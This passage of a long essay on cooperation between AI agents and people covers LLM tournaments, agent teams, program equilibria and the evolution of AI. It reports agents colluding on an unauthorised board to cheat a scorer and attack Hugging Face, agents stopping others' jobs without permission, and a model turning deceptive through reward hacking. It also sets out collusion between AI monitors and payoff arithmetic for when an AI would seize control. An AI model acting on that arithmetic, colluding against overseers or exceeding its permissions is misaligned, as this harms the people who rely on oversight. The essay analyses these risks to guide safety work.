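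To see which attitude would take over, the researchers ran a Moran process with 12 players. Each player had one attitude and drew a strategy of that kind at random for every match. When a ChatGPT-4o population started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, the aggressive ones took over in 66 percent of runs, almost exactly their starting share. Selection barely favored either aggressive or cooperative players because their payoffs were nearly equal. At the start, an aggressive player's average scores per round against each of the other 11 players added up to 21.37, and a cooperative player's to 21.38. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the totals were 16.6 for an aggressive player and 20.2 for a cooperative one, and aggressive players took over in only 36 percent of runs.

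### Whether newer models write better aggressive strategies

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often aggressive players took over, as a range across the three prompts. In the conditions with mistakes, each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed. If selection made no difference, aggressive players would take over in 33 percent of runs from an equal start and in 67 percent when they began with eight of the twelve places.

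| Model | Equal start | Equal start, mistakes | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 13–19% | 16–28% | 35–66% | 59–63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16% | 15–37% | 36–50% | 41–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
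| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |

Without mistakes, selection worked against aggression for every model. Cooperative players were the most likely to take over from an equal start in ten of the twelve combinations of newer model and prompt, and neutral players were the most likely in the other two. Mistakes removed much of this advantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes help aggressive players because an opponent can't tell whether a defection was deliberate.

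Zúñiga Bolívar had predicted that better reasoning would make aggressive strategies more effective and so shrink the advantage of cooperating. The test divided the average payoff of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones. For Claude, this ratio was about 0.60 in both generations with the direct prompt, but rose from 0.80 to 0.91 when the model revised its strategies. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 0.82 to 0.45 with the direct prompt and from 0.87 to 0.58 after revision. The prediction therefore held only for Claude's revised strategies. GPT-5.4 Mini is a smaller version of its generation, so comparing it with ChatGPT-4o may reveal little about the effect of reasoning.

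A high ratio can also mean that the aggressive strategies have become less aggressive. With the direct prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 1.00 a round against each other, the payoff from constant defection. After revision they earned 2.43, which requires a good deal of cooperation. When the revised "aggressive" strategies began as the majority, they took over in 59 percent of runs, but the populations they formed would still do fairly well.

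Differences between companies were larger than differences between generations, although Google's two models also differed. Each newer model also turned its own strategies into programs, so some of the differences may come from how well it coded. A later study by Willis and others, which Zúñiga Bolívar describes, conflicts with these results. In that study, hundreds of agents copied successful strategies from one another, and newer models made the outcome for the population worse. Nobody has yet shown whether population size or the way strategies spread explains the conflicting results.

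### How models respond when a game may soon end

A match of 1,000 rounds gives reciprocity an excellent chance to succeed. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used much shorter matches and had the models choose every move themselves. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round. The prompt stated this probability and the goal of maximising total score. Populations of 24 players included language models and ten standard strategies, such as tit for tat. The more successful types multiplied over five phases.

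The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a partner who never forgives, cooperating forever earns 3/(1 − w) on average, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is worthwhile if

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which means that w, the continuation probability, must be at least one half. A player who understands this could cooperate with such a partner when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 percent, but should defect when it is 75 percent. The models cooperated at these rates:

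| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

In the tournament where each match had a 75 percent chance of ending after every round, Gemini grew from 2 players to 16, and GPT-4o-mini had died out by the third phase. Gemini's written reasons nearly always mentioned that the game would probably end soon. GPT-4o-mini's seldom did, and when they did, they sometimes still argued for building trust. GPT-4o-mini's cooperation rate probably rose only because matches were so short. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that it never defected first, and it rarely got a second move in which to retaliate.

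Gemini's cooperation was instrumental, while GPT-4o-mini's was closer to a cooperative disposition, which selection removed once few further rounds were expected. The researchers ran each condition only once, with models that are now old, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the direction of the effect is what the theory of reciprocity predicts.

Agents that always cooperate can do more good where selection can't remove them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which a small share of agents programmed to do so is enough to stabilise cooperation among the rest. The benefit depends on how strong selection is, and it requires somebody to keep running those agents even when they earn less than others.

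Models cooperated much more in a tournament that included Gemini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and only two simpler programs, with a 10 percent chance that a match would end after each round. All three language models cooperated in at least 92 percent of their moves. Claude was the most forgiving, returning to cooperation 63 percent of the time after a partner exploited it, compared with 9 percent for Gemini. Each model started with four players. Gemini ended with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o-mini with three.

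### Competition between teams

In people, competition between groups may strengthen cooperation within them. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same effect in three small open models, using six players in two teams of three. In one condition everyone played repeated games with everyone and there were no teams. In the second, players met only members of the other team, and in the third they met both teammates and rivals. The prompts called the two moves "action_a" and "action_b". These are the shares of moves that were cooperative:

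| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates. Cogito didn't follow this pattern and answered questions about the game less accurately than the other two.

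However, the prompts gave players different goals in different conditions. Without teams, each player was told to get the highest personal score. In the combined condition, it was told to get the highest personal and group scores, so an agent that helped a teammate was partly following instructions. In the rivals-only condition, there were no teammates to help. The first move of a match seems a better test, because players didn't yet know whom they were facing. Qwen3 and Phi-4 made more cooperative first moves in the combined condition too. But two of a player's five possible opponents were teammates, so it had more reason to help an unknown opponent than it did without teams. The experiment shows that a shared goal can raise cooperation, but not that rivalry alone can.

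### One agent for each user

People increasingly use AI agents in settings where other people's agents are also working. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving several users who share a scarce resource. Either one agent served everyone, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

In one setting, agents acting for researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents had to get repairs through a shared testing system before a deadline. In the third, patients' agents tried to book urgent appointments at a full clinic, which required moving routine ones. The scores below are for two Claude models. The first two rows show the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible, and the third shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without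 leaving the displaced patient worse off.

| Setting | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software repairs | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

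Some of this looks like a social dilemma, since each agent worked for its own user and no one had told it to care about the others. But much of the loss came from agents doing too little. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. When assistants arranged a group order, somebody nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing it, but that agent often placed the order before the message arrived.

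Interfering with other users' computing jobs sometimes helped the group. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank these jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that leaves others' jobs alone can therefore leave the group worse off if nobody can decide which jobs matter most.

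Several simple changes helped. Teams of four and eight outperformed the single shared agent when an extra agent directed them and had instructions to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, three added instructions, including one against putting off urgent patients, raised Opus 5's success from 71 to 95 percent. The shared agent scored 84 percent without those instructions, so this doesn't prove that separate agents are better when both have the same guidance. For group orders, the researchers reran failed cases and blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent when they reran the cases without the block.

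### When nobody takes responsibility

Agents with a common goal can also do worse together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 while discharge cost $500. Treating only 27 of the 28, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The models therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

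The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of nine, made up of a manager who divided the work among eight programmers. For Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with a team than with one agent. It was 36 points lower for Opus 4.7 and 1 point lower for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between one agent and a team of all the models, at 3 points. More capable models didn't reliably have smaller gaps, and a model's gap on one task didn't predict its gap on another.

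Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points. This is a correlation, and it was much weaker for the news task, so other causes probably matter too.

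Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models a little. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's work, and to write down the safety requirements for everybody. The appointment made the team test and repair the program more, while the written requirements seem to have made each programmer's decisions more cautious.

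No agent in these teams gained anything by shirking, so this was not defection. The programmers mostly kept to their assigned job, which is usually what users want. But a model that shows good motives when tested alone can still be part of a team that lets patients die.

Agents can also fail together because they are too much alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents received the same traffic warning. Agents running on one model tended to react in the same way, and so kept avoiding the road that would have been quicker. Of 240 people, 129 had average journeys of under an hour, but no agent did. Copies that always make the same choice do well in a prisoner's dilemma, because if one cooperates they all do, but on the roads some drivers have to choose differently to avoid crowding.

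### An agent trained for a world that doesn't respond

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to the way developers build AI. Developers mostly train models on fixed collections of text, reward them with fixed scoring systems, and test them on fixed sets of questions, none of which react to the model. Once the model is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems do react to it, so what worked in training may stop working. The paper calls this approach "solipsistic", after the philosophical view that only one's own mind exists.

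One of its examples is a set of rival booking agents that reserve restaurant tables their users may not need. Suppose each unneeded booking gains an agent 1 point as long as restaurants behave as they did in the past. An agent trained on past data learns to make as many as it can. But restaurants respond by overbooking, and suppose this takes away 0.1 × n² points when the agent makes n such bookings. Its real score is then

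n − 0.1n²

which is highest at five bookings, falls to zero at ten and is negative beyond that. Past five, every improvement in training makes the agent worse in use. Trivedi and colleagues prove a general version of this. It applies when others react strongly enough to an agent's exploitation and their reactions hurt it.

The proof shows that an agent that ignores reactions can fail at its own goal. That alone doesn't make it uncooperative, since an agent that had anticipated the overbooking would still have made five unneeded bookings. But an agent that ignores reactions also misses the main selfish reason to cooperate, which is that others may return the favour. The Q-learners that drift into mutual defection make this mistake by treating a learning partner as part of a fixed environment. Foerster's learners avoid it and cooperate, though they care no more about each other than the Q-learners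 do. These results therefore support the argument well.

The tournaments fit the paper's argument less well. Developers trained the language models largely in the way the paper criticises, yet the models wrote reciprocal strategies that usually beat aggressive ones. This is probably because human writing, even as a fixed dataset, can teach a model a great deal about how people respond to one another. The models seemed to recognise the game's structure even when Willis and colleagues disguised it as a trade negotiation.

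Trivedi and colleagues answer a similar objection based on Tonini and Galke's team experiment. They argue that repeated meetings, known partners and fixed rules make cooperation easy, whereas AI agents in use often deal with strangers, and an operator can retrain an agent or relaunch it under another name. This is a reasonable caveat about what the tournaments can show, since cooperation collapsed when games were likely to end after one round.

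The paper argues that even a superintelligent agent could not fully predict how everyone would react to it, because no past data records the response to a system that has never existed, people will also react to the predictions, and there are too many combinations of reactions to calculate. It adds that a system which imposed good outcomes by prediction would still deny people a say in them. The first three points show that prediction would be imperfect, but an agent only needs to predict well enough to gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted its play to a number in its prompt and concluded that it should defect. Better prediction can therefore remove the mistake that the paper describes and leave an agent that cooperates only while others can retaliate.

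The studies of agent teams support the paper's broader claim that good behaviour by each agent doesn't guarantee a good result for all. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements instead of bad ones, so even a generous agent can be part of a failure to cooperate. Yet adding a few instructions or a team leader repaired much of the damage without retraining, so the models evidently could work together but lacked somebody to organise them. A manager can appoint a leader when all the agents work on one project, but nobody has that authority over agents that belong to rival firms.

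Agents that learn to cooperate with each other may do so at other people's expense. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing agents based on language models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and others in which such agents divided markets between them. They also cite a proof that Q-learners trained against themselves can learn to collude in repeated dilemmas. For the sellers, keeping prices high is mutual cooperation and cutting them is defection, but their customers would be better off if the agents defected.

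## How far the comparison with evolution holds for AI

One argument holds that a superintelligence would cooperate with people even if it cared nothing about them. Agents who meet repeatedly and know each other's records do better by cooperating than by cheating, so competition and training should both favour cooperators. A superintelligence would also see for itself that a betrayal today would end a long and profitable relationship, and it would be patient enough to value the distant future. It would need partners, because no single agent can do everything, and it could never be certain of getting away with a betrayal.

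Much of this argument has some support. Blue jays cooperated more when they had a reason to consider later rewards, and the reciprocal strategies that language models wrote usually beat aggressive ones. But it also assumes that AI development resembles evolution, that the conditions for stable cooperation hold between AIs and people, and that the gain from betrayal is never large enough to justify the risk.

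### Natural selection or domestication

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, accepted the comparison with evolution in 2023 but drew the opposite conclusion. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers release many different models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to favour AIs that deceive, seek power and are only weakly constrained by rules, since an agent that will break a rule when nobody is looking has more options than one that never will.

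In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions also cover dog breeding. Breeders have made many breeds meek by killing aggressive dogs or stopping them from reproducing. To predict an animal's character, we need to know who controls its reproduction. Developers decide which models to copy, change or withdraw, so today's AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. AI designs also change in large, deliberate steps, and companies borrow ideas from their rivals, whereas most animals change through small random mutations and inherit only from their parents.

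Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army that developed AIs to kill would have full control over which ones it copied. But Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition need not make a technology dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures that the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed at Pan Am helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power has also become safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it can go wrong in many more ways and engineers understand neural networks much less well than aircraft.

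Whether domestication works depends on how often people catch the models they don't want. Suppose models that quietly cheat their customers earn more, so companies make 5 percent more copies of them than of honest models in each generation. If buyers and regulators detect and withdraw a fraction q of the cheating models each generation, the ratio of cheating to honest models is multiplied by 1.05(1 − q). Cheating dies out if q is above about 4.8 percent and spreads if q is lower. If cheating gives a 50 percent advantage, people have to catch more than a third of the cheating models in every generation.

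Breeders can select only for what they can observe, a point Boudry and Friederich illustrate with Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". An AI that understood how people were selecting it could therefore hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accept this, but reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, and selfishness is what Hendrycks was trying to explain. This answers Hendrycks's argument, but an AI could become selfish without natural selection. Anthropic's model that learned to cheat on programming tasks became deceptive within a single course of training. Boudry and Friederich also set aside the separate argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in operation and acquire resources.

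They do agree with Hendrycks about what they call "going feral". If AIs copied themselves without human direction and competed for money and computing power, selection could produce agents that fight for dominance and resist being switched off. Even then, intelligent AIs might design their successors instead of leaving the outcome to competition.

The comparison with domestication also weakens the hopeful argument. If people decide which AIs survive, results about which strategies spread do not show what AIs will be like. A developer can keep running a cooperative model that would lose in open competition, or sell a ruthless one because customers want it. Game theory is still relevant because an AI that works out its own interests will face the same incentives whether or not selection has shaped it.

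### Which conditions hold for AI

The mechanisms that sustain cooperation in animals depend on conditions that AI systems meet to very different degrees:

| Condition | Animals | Copies of one AI | An AI dealing with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | High in families, near zero among strangers | Close to 1 if the copies want the same thing | None by descent, though designers can reward concern for people |
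| Repetition | Common in stable groups | Common, though a single run may end after one task | Lasts while people keep using the AI and it cannot take control |
| Reputation | Limited, as most animals seem to rely on direct experience | One copy's record is evidence about all of them | Developers keep records, but an AI may act differently when it thinks nobody is checking |
| Readable motives | Partly readable, from behaviour such as grooming | Potentially high, since a copy can consider what it would do itself | People read an AI's motives poorly, and it may learn to read theirs well |
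| Punishment | Wasps kill workers' eggs, and client fish chase cleaners that bite | Possible, but seldom needed if the copies' goals match | Retraining or shutdown, as long as people can enforce it |
| Need for the partner | Often high | High for work too large for one copy | High today, but lower as machines take over human work |

At present, most of the conditions in the last column are at least partly in people's favour. AI companies depend on human customers, engineers and power station workers, and they can retrain a model that misbehaves. But repetition, punishment and the need for a partner all depend on people remaining powerful or useful. Kinship doesn't, since a worker bee is just as closely related to her sister when one of them grows stronger. An AI that became strong enough to take control could decide whether its interactions with people continued.

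Copies of one AI seem best placed to cooperate. When relatedness is 1, Hamilton's rule favours any help that gives the recipient more than the helper loses. Developers also usually keep or withdraw a whole model, so its copies succeed or fail together. But identical copies can have different goals, because an instruction to serve "my user" refers to a different person for each copy. Claude copies that each served a different user shared scarce resources less well than a single copy did, and copies of OpenAI's o3 withheld information from each other. Copies' interests match fully only if they all want the same outcome, such as a cure for malaria, and don't mind which of them achieves it.

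### Copies that would sacrifice themselves for one another

A whole brain emulation is software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has made one, but copying one would be cheap. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims.

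Much of their advantage would come from being easy to delete. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and then delete the copy. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times over. Trainers could also try different ways of teaching on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best pupil as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would accept this treatment, which a self-interested emulation would try to escape.

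Some people might agree to such a life even now. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want them to care about each other. If Alice cares about both her copies, Beth and Clara, she will not want Beth to sacrifice Clara for a small gain.

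Shulman expected cheap copying to push wages down until they barely paid for an emulation's computing power. A group with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for the hardware emulations need to exist. The same willingness to die would make superorganisms dangerous in war. Suppose a country could destroy its rival with a first strike but would lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. Self-interested citizens would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism that could double its numbers every few weeks would recover its full population after a little over three doublings.

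Shulman also described how two rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty by sending joint teams of inspectors made up of copies from both sides. Regularly resetting the inspectors to an earlier saved state would erase any secrets they had learned and prevent their loyalties from drifting.

The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that animals and human organisations share values strongly in small groups such as teams, but much less across a species or a nation. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may drift apart. Constantly replacing them with fresh copies of one original would prevent the drift but also discard what they had learned. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer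 pay for its hardware.

These arguments concern copied humans, who would begin with a human fear of death. Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* extended the argument to intelligent programs in general. A language model might need less persuasion to accept being switched off, since its developers could train it not to mind. Hanson's objection about drift still applies to models that keep learning on the job, but much less to today's models, whose copies usually all run on the same fixed weights. Copies of an AI could therefore become extremely cooperative with each other, though the argument gives no reason to expect them to care about anyone outside the group.

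### Agents that read each other's code

Unrelated programs could cooperate too, even if they meet only once, as long as each can read the other's code. In a model that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed in 2004, each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program before choosing whether to cooperate. The pair of programs is a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

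*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a simple example, CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the deviating player earns at most 0. Its weakness is that it defects even against a copy of itself with one extra blank space.

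FairBot avoids this weakness by considering what the other program will do. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. At first sight two FairBots seem to be stuck, because each is waiting for a proof about the other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the logic of provability to study such programs. The solution comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

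1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. From the two programs' code, one can prove that if P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

FairBot also can't be exploited, because a sound proof system never proves that a defector will cooperate.

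Real programs cannot search for proofs forever. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a version that looks only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies of it still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The researchers let eight programs compete, including this one, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, with the same payoffs as in the donation game above. Universal defection was an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended up fully cooperative.

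In most of these populations, the proof-searcher survived alongside unconditional cooperators, which creates the same weakness as in tit for tat. If a share y of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest search for proofs, everyone earns 2, while a rare defector earns 3y. Defectors can therefore invade once y exceeds two thirds. Duclaux and colleagues used the replicator equation, which leaves out the random drift that could take a population past this point.

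These results require each program to have complete information about the other. Duclaux and colleagues also consider players with only partial information about each other's programs. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. They prove that, if neither player randomises, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, in which both defect. In their simulations, cooperation generally increased as programs received more information about one another.

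This matters for advanced AI because a neural network's weights are much harder to interpret than a short program. Anyone with a copy of the weights can read the numbers, but nobody can yet prove from them how a large model will behave. Testing is a poor substitute for proof because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a model that can tell tests from real use can deviate without detection.

Even ordinary code is hard to use in this way. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing the other program's code proved so unreliable that the top entries didn't do it. Language models are better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code for 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best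 model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88 percent of the time.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other. The model played three kinds of agent: one told only to maximise its payoffs, one told to do so without deception, and one told to do so using deception where that helped. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise payoffs took over. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and later relied more on the history of play.

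If people learn to read an AI's motives, they can decide whether to trust it, as Alice could when Bob's guilt was visible. But people cannot submit their own source code, so the AI would still have to decide whether to trust them.

### Cooperation at people's expense

Developers sometimes want AIs not to cooperate with each other. Suppose two AIs check each other's work, and each earns a reward for reporting the other's misconduct. Both would be better off if neither reported anything, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which staying silent is cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues model collusion between AIs this way and conclude that limiting what AIs know about one another may be important for safety, although that knowledge would also help AIs cooperate when people want them to.

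In July 2026, AI agents cooperated during an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, adds in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents did not free ride and often helped when it didn't benefit their own task.

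A selfish agent would have let others take the risks and then used what they learned. *Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi agent* conjectures that OpenAI had trained the model in teams that shared a reward, which taught it to give up its own score for the group's. A simpler explanation for some cases is that the volunteers had little to lose, since METR reports that some of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Under either explanation, the agents' skill at cooperating made them more dangerous to Hugging Face. This fits Byrnes's warning that agents with social instincts might not extend them to humans.

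### When one side could take control

Reciprocity deters cheating only while the victim can withdraw its help. An AI that seized control could take what it wanted without its victims' consent.

Suppose an AI and humanity play the game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. Continued cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20, to the AI. It could instead try to seize control, which would be worth 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. With a 25 percent chance of success, the attempt is worth 25 on average, so it is better than cooperating. With a 15 percent chance it is worth only 15, and the AI does better to cooperate. If V is the value of success and p is its probability, an AI that cares only about its own payoff should try when

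pV > (b − c)/(1 − w)

In the example, p must be above 20 percent.

In the hopeful argument, patience makes cooperation more valuable, but it also makes lasting control more valuable. If control is worth 10 in every round, its total value is 100 when w is 0.9. Raising w to 0.99 increases that total to 1,000 and the value of cooperation from 20 to 200, so the AI still needs a 20 percent chance of success. Greater patience would discourage a one-time theft, but not a seizure whose benefits last as long as those of cooperation.

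A patient AI can also delay a takeover attempt until it is more likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of success is 15 percent today but will be 40 percent in five rounds. Cooperating for five rounds and then attempting a takeover is worth about 32, compared with 20 for cooperating indefinitely and 15 for acting at once. The AI would therefore cooperate for the first five rounds, and that cooperation would be no evidence about what it would do later.

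On the other hand, an AI that is too weak to be confident of winning has less reason to try. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that what matters is how the value of cooperating compares with the values of successful and failed aggression. He suggests building AIs whose wants are cheap to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the difference between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force. The table shows how various changes affect the chance of success that the AI in the example would need:

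| Change to the example | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20% |
| A failed attempt also loses the AI 10 | 20 | 27% |
| People double the AI's net gain in every round | 40 | 40% |
| The AI has no use for anything beyond 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Developers will probably replace the AI soon (w = 0.5) | 4 | 4% |

The AI with limited wants is by far the safest, because most of what it could seize is worth nothing to it. The last row shows a problem with relying on the threat of shutdown. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon no matter how it behaves has little to lose by rebelling. The threat works better if shutdown is likely only when the AI misbehaves.

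All these figures assume that the AI cares only about its own payoff. An AI that also cared about people would count their losses against the value of a takeover. The calculation is a worst case for human safety, which is the relevant case for an argument that a superintelligence would cooperate even if it didn't care about anyone.

### Mutualism, avoidance and trade

In nature, unequal power does not always lead to conflict. Many of the cleaner wrasse's client fish are big enough to swallow it, but they let it eat their parasites because they will need it again. This protects the wrasse only as long as nothing else removes parasites better. Similarly, people keep far fewer horses now that engines do the heavy work, and they keep them mostly for pleasure. An AI might protect people while it needed them to build computer chips and stop once it had robots that could do the job.

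Other animals stay out of each other's way. In Maynard Smith and Parker's theory of unequal contests, two animals can often avoid a fight if both can see which is stronger, because the weaker one withdraws. An AI might likewise leave people alone if a conflict would damage things it valued or if it could find what it needed in space. But an animal that withdraws gives up the territory or the food, and people have nowhere else to go if an AI wants the Earth's land and energy.

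A more encouraging argument from economics is that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 pages of software or make 10 repairs, while a person can write 1 page or make 1 repair. The AI gives up 10 pages for each repair it makes, while a person gives up only 1. If the AI instead gives a person 5 pages to make a repair, the AI gains 5 pages and the person gains 4.

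Comparative advantage explains why a more capable AI might trade with people, since trade leaves both sides better off than isolation. But the argument depends on the assumption that people keep what they own. Suppose the energy and materials that support one person for an hour could run a machine that makes two repairs in that hour. An AI with no concern for people would gain more by taking those resources than by trading.

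### Laws that make cooperation pay

Human societies deal with theft mainly through law. In 2024 the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving capable AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that without such rights, people and AIs with different goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma. People would have reason to switch off an AI they feared, and an AI that expected this would have reason to act first. Contracts would let the two sides start with small exchanges, and each success would give both a reason to continue. The vampire bats similarly groomed strangers before giving them blood.

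In the table's terms, rights would raise both the AI's gains from cooperating and the chance that the relationship lasts. If secure property moved the AI from the last row to the first, it would need a 20 percent chance of success, rather than 4 percent, for rebelling to make sense.

Property also gives an AI the means to become more powerful. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0. Legal rights raise the value of cooperation from 20 to 30, but the wealth the AI accumulates raises its chance of seizing control from 15 to 35 percent. Cooperation then goes from being 5 points better than attempting a takeover to 5 points worse. AI rights would therefore need to come with limits on how much power any one system could gather, or with other AIs and institutions strong enough to stop a takeover.

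Enforcement is the harder problem. Courts can hold a rich person to a contract because the state is stronger than the person, but an AI that could defeat the state would obey the law only if it chose to. If there were many AIs, they might all value a legal system that protected them from one another, and any AI that robbed people might alarm the rest. This would help people as long as the same system protected their property. But AIs could also agree on rules that protected only themselves, as human societies did when they enforced contracts between slave owners and denied slaves any rights.

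People would have to keep their side of the bargain too. If an AI expects the next government to confiscate its property, owning that property gives it little reason to cooperate now. Courts would help make people's promise believable by ruling against human owners when an AI is in the right, and they would have to build that record while people were still strong enough to break that promise.
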